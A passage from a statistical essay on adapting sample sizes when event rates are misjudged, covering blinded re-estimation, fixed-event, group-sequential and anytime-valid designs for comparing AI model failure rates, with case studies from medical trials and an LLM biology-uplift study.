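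An announced size gives away much more when the rule uses the estimated treatment effect, since an observer can then work back to the effect. FDA and ICH suggest several safeguards against this, most of which also suit a blinded look:

- Allow only a few possible sizes. Under the model wording, a final size of 2,500 means only that the second count found 68 or fewer failures. Even with a known baseline of 2%, the new model could then be better or worse than the old one.
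- Put the general approach in the protocol and the exact rule in a document that fewer people can read. The testers still have to date and store that document before the study begins, and should publish it afterwards.
- Tell the people collecting data only that they haven't reached the target yet.
- Keep the pooled count away from anyone who runs the study. The old model's failure rate may be public, so the count is often the only part that the developer can still hide.

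Coarse steps require extra observations. A pooled rate of 2.8% calls for about 1,225 prompts per arm, but the model wording would require 2,500. The extra prompts matter little when a script collects and judges the answers. In a trial that exposes patients to risk, I would use finer steps and rely more on restricting who learns the new size.

### A look that nobody planned

Many studies have no rule in place when someone notices that events are scarce. The ICH E20 draft does not cover unplanned changes. Unless patient safety is at risk, FDA strongly discourages companies from basing such changes on comparative results without first discussing them with the agency. It is more tolerant when the reason comes from outside the trial. For example, if another laboratory reports that the old model fails on only 2% of similar prompts, the testers can enlarge their study to 2,320 per arm without looking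 at their own data. But as FDA points out, it is hard for them to prove that their own results played no part if they have had access to results by arm.

An unplanned look at the testers' own pooled count can be defensible too. Suppose they find only 8 failures in 552 answers while checking for missing verdicts. They have a good case for enlarging the study if nobody has seen the failures by model and they still aim to detect a halving of the failure rate. They should put the pooled rate into their original formula and accept whatever size it gives. Before anyone opens the labels, they should also commit to Posch and Proschan's exact test stratified by stage, which doesn't depend on a rule written in advance.

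The testers need to write the amendment on the day they make the change. It should explain why they looked at the data and give the pooled count and number of judged answers, the old and new sample sizes, and the calculation that connects them. It should also list everyone who had access to results by model, with a log to support the list. This can be difficult in an AI evaluation because a single file often holds every answer, verdict and model name. In the final report, the testers can include three items that the E20 draft requires of planned adaptive trials: the date of unblinding, any differences between the results before and after the change, and any sign that the conduct of the study changed at that point.

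A reader who has these details can repeat the calculation. Suppose a study ends as planned with 552 prompts per arm, 40 failures by the old model, 26 by the new one, and a p-value of 0.08. The testers then run another 552 prompts per arm because the study was "underpowered". But the pooled failure rate is 66 in 1,104, or 6%, as the planner assumed, so the formula still gives 552 per arm. The event rate doesn't justify the extension, and the testers are trying to rescue a disappointing result. If they ran the extra prompts whenever the first test was not significant, then tested all the data at the usual 5% level, they would declare a difference between equally safe models about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

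The harder case is a study in which the assumed rate was wrong but the testers noticed only after comparing the arms. If 552 prompts per arm produce 11 failures against 6, the pooled rate is 1.5% and the formula gives a sample size of about 2,260 per arm. The arithmetic is correct, but the testers have already seen a p-value of 0.22. If the same 17 failures had split 13 to 4, the result would have been significant and they would probably have stopped there. The decision to continue therefore depends on how the failures split between the arms, even though the calculation uses only the pooled rate.

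The size of the change can also reveal a rescue. If the formula gives 2,400 prompts per arm and the testers add just enough to push a p-value of 0.06 below 0.05, they weren't correcting the assumed failure rate. Introducing a new outcome, target effect or final test at the same time is also suspicious. If the report omits the pooled count at the look or who had seen the results by arm, the reader can't rule out a rescue, and I would treat the final p-value as exploratory. Testers who have already seen the comparison should report the original result as it stands. They can then run a new study, or extend the old one using a method designed for unblinded changes.

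## Other procedures and when to prefer them

Blinded re-estimation adjusts the number of prompts so that the study ends with enough failures. Testers can get the same protection more directly by fixing the number of failures in advance and running prompts until they reach it. Neither method helps if the planner was wrong about the effect. Correcting that error requires comparing the models while the study is still running, which raises the risk of a false positive. Combination tests, group-sequential designs and anytime-valid tests all allow such comparisons, and each limits that risk in a different way.

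### Stopping at a fixed number of failures

*Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* notes that survival trials commonly follow patients until a set number of events has occurred. The same idea works for yes-or-no outcomes if events are rare. Suppose testers send equal numbers of prompts to an old model and a new one. If the models are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to come from either. If the new model halves the failure rate, the old model produces on average two failures for every one from the new model, so each failure has a one-in-three chance of coming from the new model.

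Heimann, Von Tress and Gasparini (2014), in *Exact and Asymptotic Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates*, give the general formula. If a share $q$ of observations goes to the new arm and the ratio of the event rates is $\lambda$, the probability that an event falls in the new arm is

$$\rho=\frac{\lambda q}{\lambda q+1-q}$$

The baseline rate doesn't appear in this formula. The comparison is now like testing whether a coin is fair when the alternative is that it lands heads a third of the time. For 80% power and a two-sided level of 5%, the number of failures needed is

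$$\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}+0.842\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}}{\tfrac12-\tfrac13}\right)^2\approx 68$$

The usual formula for survival trials, $4(1.96+0.842)^2/(\ln\lambda)^2$, gives 65 failures. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact test first reaches 80% power at 72 failures. With 72, the testers declare the new model safer if it produced 27 or fewer of them, and less safe if it produced 45 or more. This rule has a false-positive rate of 4.4% and 81% power to detect a halving of the failure rate. The table compares the number of prompts this rule requires with the sample sizes from the two-proportion formula.

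| True baseline rate | Prompts per arm, two-proportion formula | Average prompts per arm to reach 72 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 258 | 300 |
| 8% | 552 | 600 |
| 4% | 1,141 | 1,200 |
| 2% | 2,318 | 2,400 |

The fixed count takes only slightly more prompts, and testers can choose it without knowing the baseline. The excess is largest at 16% because the rule ignores the harmless answers, which carry some information when failures are common. Heimann and colleagues prove that this loss is negligible at small event rates, and in their simulations it becomes visible at 50%.

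*Event-driven planning of two-armed trials with a binary endpoint* (2026) starts from the contrast between survival trials, which planners size by the number of events, and trials with a yes-or-no outcome, which need a guess at the event probability. Its example is a trial of an antibiotic injection to prevent a serious eye infection after cataract surgery. About 0.1% of patients get the infection, and the researchers hoped to halve that. With 60% of patients assigned to the antibiotic, the trial needs 94 infections for 90% power, which means more than 100,000 patients. If the trial fixed the number of patients instead, it could end with far fewer infections than expected, a bad result for such a large investment.

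The drawback is that the length of the study is not known in advance. The total number of observations has mean $r/\pi$ and variance $r(1-\pi)/\pi^2$, where $r$ is the target number of events and $\pi$ is the pooled rate. At a true baseline of 2%, reaching 72 failures takes 4,800 prompts on average, but chance alone can put the total between about 3,800 and 6,000. If the baseline is 0.02%, the average is 480,000. A cap limits the number of observations, but a study that reaches the cap first will have too few failures.

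In trials, event-driven interim analyses can also come too late. Pan and Cai (2026), in *Interim Monitoring as an Information—Time Alignment Problem*, warn of "substantial and unpredictable calendar delays" when events are sparse. By the time of the analysis, a trial may have enrolled most of its patients, so stopping early saves little. For single-arm trials, Pan and Cai propose fixing a group of patients and analyzing their results after a set period of follow-up. This makes the analysis date more predictable but no longer fixes the number of events.

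A planner can also fix the number of events and use blinded re-estimation to decide how many patients to enroll. *Design of a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind multicentre study* describes a trial of colchicine for knee and hip arthritis in which the event is a joint replacement. The trial needs at least 380 events to detect a 25% reduction with 80% power. The investigators will adjust the number of patients according to the pooled event count and the speed of enrollment, so that the study can collect those events within 4.5 years. An AI evaluation rarely needs this, because the testers see each outcome almost immediately and can run more prompts.

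### Conditional power and the temptation to extend

Stopping at a fixed number of failures protects the test's power against a wrong baseline failure rate, but not against a wrong effect size. If the new model reduces failures by 30% instead of 50%, 72 failures give only about 30% power, and the testers would need about 250. They can discover that the effect is smaller only by counting each model's failures separately.

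*Conditional power* is the probability of a significant final result, given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) lists the usual assumptions: the planned effect, the effect observed so far, or no effect. Suppose the testers unblind the data after 36 failures and find 21 from the old model and 15 from the new one. The result at 72 failures will be significant only if the new model produces at most 12 of the next 36. The probability of that is 58% if the new model halves the failure rate, 20% if the observed split continues, and 3.3% if the models are equally safe.

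The new model is ahead, but on the present trend the study will probably miss significance, so the testers may want to extend it. Suppose they continue to 138 failures and then apply the ordinary exact test. The new model can then have up to 57 failures in total, or 42 of the next 102, and still pass. If the models are equally safe, the extension raises the probability of a false positive from this point to 4.6%, from 3.3% under the original plan.

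An extension doesn't always raise the false-positive rate. If the split had been 23 to 13, the planned study would have had a 12% chance of a false claim that the new model is safer, and extending it to 138 failures would have reduced that chance to 10%, because more data dilute a large lucky lead. An extension can't raise the false-positive rate if conditional power under the observed trend is at least one half. The increase comes from extending only the studies with smaller leads, or from stopping as soon as the result is significant.

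The worst-case false positive rate is 6.2%. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the standardized differences in the data before and after the look, and suppose the testers can choose any size for the remaining study. If $Z_1$ is between 0 and 1.96, the most favorable size makes the final result significant whenever $Z_2$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.96^2-Z_1^2}$. When both differences favor the new model, the testers therefore get a false positive whenever $(Z_1,Z_2)$ lies outside the circle of radius 1.96 centered at the origin, which has probability $\tfrac14e^{-1.96^2/2}$, or 3.7%. The cases in which only one difference favors the new model add the other 2.5%.

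Żebrowska and colleagues found the same maximum for a fully unblinded trial with a nominal one-sided level of 2.5%. The E20 draft published by FDA warns that changing the sample size according to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change. A rule that permits only moderate extensions inflates that rate less, but the planner has to calculate by how much.

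### Combination tests

A *combination test* removes this inflation by fixing how much each stage counts before anyone sees the data. The analyst computes a separate one-sided p-value for each stage, converts it to a normal score, and combines the scores:

$$Z=\sqrt{w}\,Z_1+\sqrt{1-w}\,Z_2$$

The weight $w$ comes from the original plan, so it is one half if the testers planned to look halfway. If the models are equally safe, the new data give a valid p-value whatever size the testers choose for the second stage. The false-positive rate therefore stays at or below its nominal level, even if they choose the size after seeing the difference.

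Suppose the extended study produces 60 further failures from the old model and 42 from the new one. An exact test that pools both stages and ignores the fact that the study was extended compares 81 failures with 57 and just reaches significance, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0498. The separate stages have z-scores of 0.83 and 1.69, which combine with equal weights to 1.78. This is below 1.96 and gives a p-value of about 0.075. The ordinary test would have declared the new model safer because of a difference of a few failures, which the extension made easier to reach.

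The fixed weights waste some information. The second stage supplied 102 of the 138 failures but received only half the weight, so the study needed about 6% more failures than a fixed design with the same power. If the second stage had supplied 360 failures, the excess would have been about 27%.

A larger problem is that the interim estimate is a poor guide to the right sample size. A split of 21 to 15 gives an estimated ratio of 0.71, but its 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 1.39. A new study would need about 280 failures to detect a ratio of 0.71 and about 32 to detect 0.37, and the interval also includes 1, which would mean no benefit. Testers willing to collect several hundred failures can plan for that number from the start and stop early if the effect is large. Unblinded re-estimation makes more sense if a sponsor will pay for the larger study only after seeing an encouraging result, or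 if new information requires an unplanned change.

### Group-sequential designs

A *group-sequential design* sets a maximum size and a small number of looks, and divides the permitted false-positive rate among those looks. Testing at the 5% level at each of five equally spaced looks gives a false-positive rate of about 14%. Ciolino and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial in which both treatments have a true success rate of 30%. With 143 participants per arm, one arm has 45 successes and the other 29, for a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial the gap is still 16 successes, but the p-value has risen to 0.212.

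The two most common boundaries are Pocock's and O'Brien-Fleming. With five looks, Pocock's requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look, while O'Brien-Fleming is extremely strict at first but requires only a p-value below about 0.04 at the last. Most planners of a confirmatory study will prefer O'Brien-Fleming, because a final p-value of 0.03 still counts as significant.

For the two models, an O'Brien-Fleming design with looks at 36 and 72 failures allows two-sided p-values of up to about 0.005 at the first look and 0.048 at the second. In whole numbers, the boundary is:

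- At 36 failures, stop and declare the new model safer if it produced 9 or fewer, or less safe if it produced 27 or more.
- At 72 failures, declare it safer if it produced 27 or fewer, or less safe if it produced 45 or more.

The overall false-positive rate is 4.6%. If the new model halves the failure rate, the study has a 19% chance of stopping at the first look, and on average it ends after 65 failures. The early look doesn't increase the maximum number of failures because the test at 72 failures alone had a false-positive rate of 4.4%, below the permitted 5%. The eye-infection trial had a similar unused margin, so Heimann and colleagues could check for success after every infection without raising the target above 94, but the trial had almost no chance of stopping before 30 infections.

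The testers can also stop for *futility*, when the study is unlikely to succeed. Ciolino and colleagues give a conditional power below 10% to 20% as the typical threshold. If the new model produced 18 or more of the first 36 failures, its conditional power would be at most 19%, even if it really halves the failure rate. This rule would stop 57% of studies of equally safe models at the halfway point and reduce power by less than half a percentage point. But stopping would prevent the testers from confirming that a new model is worse, so a developer who needs that answer should let the study continue.

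In other designs, early looks do increase the maximum size. In *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the maximum total for a Pocock design with a measured outcome and 90% power rises from 168 patients with one analysis to 184 with two, 200 with five and 220 with ten. *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) compares the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries in trials of repeated events, where the treatment reduces the event rate by 30%. With five looks, the maximum size of an arm rises from 604 patients to 619 with O'Brien-Fleming and to 732, about a fifth more, with Pocock. The average amount of information collected before stopping falls by 17% with O'Brien-Fleming and 20% with Pocock, so Pocock gives only a slightly larger average reduction for its much larger maximum.

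The looks don't have to happen when planned. An *alpha-spending function* sets how much of the false-positive rate the testers may use by each point in the study, and the analyst recalculates the boundary from the actual count. *Vaccine efficacy trial design*, a guide to the R package gsDesign, demonstrates this with the Sputnik vaccine trial, in which three quarters of participants received the vaccine. The guide's example plans looks at 31, 48 and 68 cases, but the trial's data were available at 20 and then 78 cases. The recalculated boundary at 78 allows up to 44 cases in the vaccine group, and the trial had 16.

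Early stopping exaggerates the estimated effect. If the two-model study stops for success at 36 failures, the observed ratio is at most 9 to 27, or one third, even when the true ratio is one half. The testers should use an estimate that corrects for this, or at least report the exaggeration. They should also schedule the interim looks by the number of failures, because a maximum number of prompts will produce too few failures if the baseline failure rate is lower than planned.

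A planner can combine early stopping with sample size re-estimation. EAST-STROKE, a trial of early treatment for an irregular heartbeat after stroke, is designed to allow both once half of its expected 351 events have occurred. According to *Early treatment of Atrial fibrillation for Stroke prevention Trial in acute STROKE*, planned enrollment is 1,746 patients and can rise to at most 2,620.

### Testing after every failure

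Testers who want to check the results whenever they like can use an *anytime-valid* method, which keeps the false-positive rate within its limit no matter how often they look or why they stop. Many of these methods use an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that behaves like a gambler's balance, starting at one dollar. If there is no difference between the models, the bets are fair or worse, so the expected balance never exceeds one. The probability that the balance ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. To keep the chance of falsely declaring the new model safer to at most 2.5%, the testers wait until the balance reaches 40 before declaring it safer.

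A natural bet for the two models is that the new one halves the failure rate. If it does, a given failure comes from the old model with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. Each probability would be 1/2 if the models failed equally often, so the testers multiply the balance by 4/3 after each failure from the old model and by 2/3 after each failure from the new one. After 21 failures from the old model and 15 from the new one, the balance is about 0.96, so the bets have gained nothing. If the counts are 27 and 9 instead, the balance is about 61 and the testers can stop.

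This test can take far fewer prompts if the effect is very large. If the old model fails on 2% of prompts and the new one never fails, the e-value passes 40 after 13 failures, or about 1,300 prompts in total. A study that waits for 72 failures would take about 7,200. But late in the study, this test is stricter than the ordinary exact test. At 72 failures, the e-value passes 40 only if the new model has 24 or fewer of them, while the exact test allows up to 27.

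To achieve 80% power to detect a halving, the testers need to allow for about 95 failures instead of 72, roughly a third more. Ten Pocock looks would raise the maximum by a similar amount. If the model really halves the failure rate, a study with that maximum of 95 would end after about 60 failures on average. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) estimates the maximum for survival trials in the same way, by simulating studies and finding the number of events by which the desired share have stopped.

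The bet also has to suit the size of the effect. If the new model reduces failures by less than about 29%, the logarithm of the balance falls on average with each failure, so over a long study the balance tends toward zero even though the new model is safer. The testers can spread the initial dollar over bets on several possible effects, but a halving of the failure rate then takes longer to detect.

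A *confidence sequence* gives an interval for the effect after every failure. A 95% sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look, so the testers can stop at any time and report the current interval. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single, preplanned look, but it is narrower at the same sample size.

### Which procedure to choose

For most comparisons of two AI models with rare failures, a fixed number of failures with one early look is the best choice. It doesn't require a guess at the baseline failure rate, its exact test can be stated in two lines of a protocol, and testers can usually tolerate some uncertainty about the number of prompts. Blinded re-estimation is better when the number of observations must be settled soon after the look, for a budget or a hospital, or when nobody should see results by arm. Anytime-valid methods suit a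 developer who monitors models continuously and can't commit to a schedule. The figures in the table are for detecting a halving of the failure rate with about 80% power.

| Procedure | What it looks at | Wrong rate | Wrong effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded re-estimation | Pooled rate at one or two looks | Protects | Doesn't protect | An imprecise final size if the look comes too early |
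| Fixed number of failures | Pooled count | Protects | Doesn't protect | 72 failures, with an unknown number of prompts |
| Unblinded re-estimation with a combination test | Failures by model at the look | Protects if the size is in failures | Protects, but from a noisy estimate | About 6% more failures after an extension from 72 to 138 |
| Group-sequential design with two looks | Failures by model at 36 and 72 | Protects if the looks are set in failures | Saves prompts if the effect is larger than planned; a smaller effect needs a larger maximum | At most 72 failures, 65 on average |
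| Anytime-valid test | Failures by model, after every failure | Protects | Can stop very early for a large effect; a small one needs different bets and more failures | At most about 95 failures, about 60 on average |

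## What happened in trials whose assumed rates were wrong

Published examples are scarce. The 2023 systematic review includes only 27 trials that re-estimated their sample size, and investigators rarely check afterwards whether the new size was right. The results differed widely in three medical trials that planned or carried out a blinded look. A fourth trial tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Its assumed rates were at least as wrong, but the investigators had no practical way to add participants.

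### Malaria prevention: nearly three times the expected events

Young children who leave the hospital after severe anemia often return or die within six months. *Malaria chemoprevention with monthly dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine for the post-discharge management of severe anaemia* (Kwambai, Dhabangi and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in Uganda and Kenya in which half the children get three monthly courses of a malaria drug and half get a placebo. An event is a death or a readmission for any cause.

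The investigators assumed 469 events per 1,000 child-years with placebo and 328 with the drug, for a pooled rate of 399. They needed 2,212 children to detect this 30% reduction with 90% power. During the first year, the pooled rate was 1,120, nearly three times the assumed rate. They had also expected to lose about 15% of the children before the end of follow-up, but lost only 7% of the first 533.

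On the advice of the trial's monitoring and steering committees, the team re-estimated the sample size without separating the data by arm. The higher rate alone would have reduced the trial to about 790 children if the ratio had been held fixed. The team settled on 1,040 children, and also lowered the power to 80% and the target to a 25% reduction, from 1,152 events per 1,000 child-years to 864.

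The new size still gives 90% power to detect a 28.7% reduction, which is slightly better than the original plan. This check matters because changing the target and the power along with the rate can hide a weakened design. The team cut the sample size by less than it could have so that the trial could detect a smaller effect. The revised rates average 1,008, a tenth below the observed rate, which leaves some room for later children to have fewer events than the early ones.

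After the correction, the investigators needed to recruit nearly 1,200 fewer children. Even at the revised rates, the smaller trial should also record more events than originally planned, about 430 instead of 340. But some of these will be repeat admissions of the same child, which provide less information than the same number of events in different children.

Kwambai and colleagues chose a blinded re-estimation over an interim comparison of the arms because they had no money to extend recruitment. If an interim result had shown that they needed more children, they couldn't have enrolled them.

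### Wound infections: a stopping rule that misread the pooled rate

In the NP-SSI trial, surgeons at the University Hospital Regensburg tested a dressing that applies suction to a closed wound for seven days after surgery on the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. The event was an infection of the incision within 30 days. Brennfleck, Linsenmeier and colleagues (2020) published the protocol as *Negative pressure wound therapy (NPWT) on closed incisions*.

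The team assumed an infection rate of 25% with an ordinary dressing and 10% with suction. The 25% had unusually good support because it came from 342 of the department's recent patients who would have qualified for the trial. The 10% was a guess based on the most successful earlier trials, and the team called it very optimistic. With 80% power and a 10% allowance for missing data, the trial needed 222 patients.

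The protocol scheduled a blinded look after 111 patients. If the recalculated sample size was below 111, recruitment would stop. If it was above 450, the team would consider the effect of the dressing too small and end the trial for futility.

This futility rule couldn't work as intended, because a pooled rate doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the planners held the 15-point difference fixed, the formula never gives a total above about 350 patients, or 385 with the allowance for missing data, so the trial could not reach the limit of 450 at any infection rate. If they held the 60% relative reduction fixed, 10 or fewer infections among the 111 patients would end the trial. But a count that low could also mean that the dressing prevented every infection, in which case the rule would stop the trial for having a small effect when the effect was very large.

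Linsenmeier (2024) reports the outcome in a German dissertation, *Unterdruckbehandlung verschlossener chirurgischer Wunden zur Prävention von Wundinfektionen in der hepato-pankreatiko-biliären Chirurgie*. Among 145 patients analyzed, infections occurred in 9 of 68 with the suction dressing (13.2%) and 11 of 77 with the ordinary one (14.3%). The dissertation's summary swaps the arm sizes in one place, but the difference would be far from significant either way.

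The observed rate with ordinary dressings was little more than half the assumed 25%, despite the 342 earlier patients. The pooled rate was 13.8%, compared with a planned 17.5%. A blinded calculation at 13.8% gives very different answers depending on the effect held fixed:

| Effect held fixed | Implied infection rates | Patients needed for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 15-point difference | 21.3% and 6.3% | 164 |
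| 60% relative reduction | 19.7% and 7.9% | 265 |

The original plan required 200 patients for analysis, so one choice shrinks the trial and the other enlarges it. MedPath's *Negative pressure wound therapy (NPWT) on closed incisions*, a third-party copy of the trial's register entry, lists the study as complete with a recruitment figure of 164. This matches the first row of the table, but it may be a coincidence, since the entry doesn't explain the number and the table's calculation omits the protocol's 10% allowance for missing data.

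The planned 15-point reduction in infections is unlikely, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points fewer infections with suction to 10 points more. The interval for the relative effect runs from a 59% reduction to a doubling, so the trial doesn't rule out the planned relative reduction or a large increase. Linsenmeier concludes that the small benefit and high cost don't justify wide use of the dressing. That is a reasonable decision about spending, but the trial has too little data to show that the dressing doesn't work.

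### Breast cancer surgery: the expected total in the wrong arms

The breast cancer trial in *Follow up after sample size re-estimation in a breast cancer randomized trial* (Hade, Young and Love, 2019) is valuable because the investigators revisited their blinded estimates after it ended. The trial recruited premenopausal women in the Philippines, Vietnam and Morocco who were to have their ovaries removed along with the breast tumor. One group had surgery within six days, and the other waited for the second half of the menstrual cycle. Earlier research suggested that waiting might delay recurrence.

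An event was a recurrence or death. The planners assumed that 28% of the immediate-surgery group would have an event within three years and 40% within five. They hoped for a hazard ratio of 0.58, meaning that women who waited would have events at 58% of that group's rate. Testing for this effect required 113 events from 340 women.

During the trial, the team began to worry that the assumed event rate was too high. Following the women for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because other trials had suggested that the difference between such groups fades with time. Nobody had planned a re-estimation, so the team and its monitoring committee agreed to do it blinded, so that nobody would suspect them of enlarging the trial to rescue a disappointing result.

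The first 278 women had an average follow-up of only 1.2 years, too short to estimate a five-year rate, so the team combined their unlabelled data with data from 98 patients in an earlier trial. The team then drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples taken with replacement) from these data and calculated a sample size from each. Its rule was to use the 80th percentile of these sizes, which is cautious because it corresponds to fewer events than in a typical sample. At that percentile, the event probabilities in the immediate-surgery group were 24% at three years and 40% at five. These were close enough to the planned probabilities that, by this calculation, the trial did not need a larger sample.

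The trial grew anyway, because outside evidence suggested that the target hazard ratio of 0.58 was too optimistic. The team changed the target to 0.65, which required 175 events and raised the planned enrollment to 510 women.

The later check compared each estimate with what happened in the immediate-surgery group:

| Source of the estimate | Event within 3 years | Event within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
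| Earlier trial | 16% | 26% |
| Original plan | 28% | 40% |
| Value used at the blinded look | 24% | 40% |
| Final result, women included in the look | 22% | 33% |
| Final result, all women in the group | 18% | 29% |

Hade and colleagues judge that the procedure performed reasonably well. That is fair for the three-year figure but generous for the five-year one, which was more than a third too high for the group as a whole. The earlier trial alone would have given a better forecast. Part of the error came from who joined first. One hospital supplied 42% of the women in the interim look but 64% of the events, and its patients had more advanced cancer and less access to radiotherapy. A pilot can only predict the rest of a study if the later observations resemble the early ones. An AI evaluation would have the same problem if testers ran their most hostile prompts first.

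The larger problem was in the delayed-surgery arm. The plan assumed a hazard ratio of 0.58, with five-year event probabilities of 40% for immediate surgery and about 26% for delayed surgery. The final probabilities were 29% for immediate surgery and 36% for delayed surgery, but both pairs average about 33%. The first 340 women eventually had 116 events, close to the planned 113. Anyone watching only the total would have thought the trial was on course, even though the women who waited were doing worse than those who didn't.

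The final hazard ratio, with 509 women, was 1.24 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.68). In the first 340 women, it was 1.25 (0.86 to 1.79). Adding 169 women narrowed the interval by about 17% but didn't change the conclusion. Hade and colleagues cite a stroke-prevention trial in which a larger sample also made no meaningful difference to the result.

An unblinded look at the time of the re-estimation would have shown a hazard ratio already at 1.32, but the estimate was too imprecise to cross a standard futility boundary. Hade and colleagues recommend a gatekeeping rule instead, in which the monitoring committee sees the comparison and approves an increase only if the estimated benefit exceeds a preset minimum. Any minimum that required some benefit would have blocked this increase. The rule stops a team from adding patients to test a treatment that seems not to work, but a few unlucky early events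 can also block an increase needed to test a useful treatment. It makes most sense when extra observations are expensive or expose people to risk.

### The AI biology trial

AI developers worry that language models could help people without training make dangerous viruses. Models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a novice can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks using harmless materials. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

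The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The planners estimated a success rate for each task from pilot simulations and combined them. They assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would also tend to succeed at producing the virus. This raised the expected overall success rate in the internet group to 18.8%, compared with 13% if the tasks had been independent. They expected 40.4% in the group with models. Detecting this 21.6-point difference with 90% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, required about 75 participants per group.

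| Task | Assumed success, internet / with models | Observed success, internet / with models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% / 58% | 55% / 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18% / 16% |
| Virus production | 42% / 63% | 12% / 18% |
| All three | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% |

Only 5 people in the internet group and 4 in the group with models completed all three tasks. The planners' estimate for cell culture was accurate in the internet group, but the other two tasks were far harder than they expected. These errors compounded because the main outcome required success at every task.

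Other forecasts were closer but still too high. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted overall success rates of 12% and 27%. A trial planned on those figures would have needed about 118 participants per arm.

Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish. A pilot of 20 people using only the internet could have given some warning. At the observed success rate of 6.6%, it would have had a 62% chance of producing at most one success, compared with 9% at the assumed rate of 18.8%. But each person would have needed the full eight weeks, and a pilot that small could easily have missed the problem.

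### What a blinded look would have shown

Nine successes among 153 participants give a pooled rate of 5.9%, one fifth of the planned 29.6%. Suppose someone had counted those successes without knowing the groups, then recalculated the sample size with the original significance level and power. The answer again depends on how the planner measures the effect:

| Effect held fixed | Implied success, internet / with models | Participants per arm |
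|---|---|---|
| Difference of 21.6 points | −4.9% / 16.7% | Impossible |
| Ratio of 2.15 | 3.7% / 8.0% | About 510 |
| Odds ratio of 2.9 | 3.1% / 8.6% | About 310 |

The planned difference is impossible at this pooled rate. With the ratio fixed, the trial would have needed more than 1,000 people, nearly 900 more than the original 153. That estimate is very rough because it is based on nine events, and the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere from 270 to 1,100 per arm.

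The team couldn't have used this information during the trial. An independent statistician randomized all the participants in one batch, and they all worked during the same eight weeks. By the time anyone could count the successes, nobody was left to enroll. In the medical trials, hospitals recruited gradually, so investigators could use data from the first patients to decide how many more to include.

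The team could in principle have recruited more people after the summer, before opening the group labels. But reaching 510 per arm would have taken almost six more studies of the same size, each with eight weeks of supervised laboratory access. Later participants would also have received a different intervention, because the models would have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial itself, and participants received access to them.

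Recruiting in two halves would have been more realistic. A first group of 76 people would have produced about 22 successes at the planned rates, but only four or five at the observed rates. Four or five successes are too few to calculate a reliable sample size, but more than enough to show that the plan had failed. The team could then have given the second group more time or chosen a main outcome that more people could reach. Because the two halves would then have measured different things, the team would have had to analyze them separately, or at least plan how to combine them.

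### How much the main result can exclude

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the planned ratio of 2.15, so the trial can't rule out the relative benefit that its planners expected. The absolute difference is much more informative, because its interval runs from about 9 points worse with models to 6 points better, well below the planned gain of 21.6 points. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models didn't turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it leaves open whether they doubled a small chance of success.

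Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in its summary that one or two lucky participants can change the result when only about 6% of people succeed. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead of the internet group. To show a statistically significant benefit, it would have needed 13 successes against the internet group's 5.

Hong and colleagues estimate that at the observed baseline the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The planned odds ratio was 2.9, so the loss of power looks modest if the planned effect is defined as an odds ratio. If it is instead defined as models roughly doubling the success rate (a ratio of 2.15), it corresponds to an odds ratio of only 2.3 at a baseline of 6.6%. The power to detect that was probably below 50%, so the trial was badly underpowered for an effect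 defined this way.

### Changes before unblinding

The team made two important changes after the study began but before anyone analyzing the data knew which group each result came from. It had registered a two-proportion z-test, the one-sided counterpart of the chi-squared test, but replaced it with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. It also reduced the amount of virus required for success to one fifth of the original threshold. Participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed, so the team set the new threshold to match what its own staff could achieve.

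Protection against bias was stronger than in most AI evaluations. The two couriers who collected the samples knew which group each came from, but they took no part in the design, assessment or analysis. Staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them, so the order of arrival did not reveal a sample's group. Participants unavoidably knew which tools they had.

The change of test is easy to defend because it was made in response to the low total. Posch and Proschan describe a loophole in which researchers choose between two tests after seeing the total. That made no difference here, because the group with models had fewer successes and neither test could have found a benefit. Fisher's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.759.

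The new threshold is a more serious change because it alters what counts as success. It couldn't favor either group if the people who set it had no information about the groups, and a task that the staff couldn't complete would have been a poor test of novices. But the planned success rates for virus production were based on a harder threshold than the observed rates. Even with the easier threshold, both groups succeeded less than a third as often as the planners had assumed.

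Neither change could restore the lost power. Even with the lower threshold, only nine people succeeded at all three tasks.

### The analysis added afterwards

After finding so few overall successes, Hong and colleagues analyzed the individual tasks, which had more successes, including 95 in cell culture alone. They fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks: the three core ones, a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, and a test for measuring RNA. The model estimates an effect for each task but pulls these estimates toward a shared average, and it allows for differences in participants' skill.

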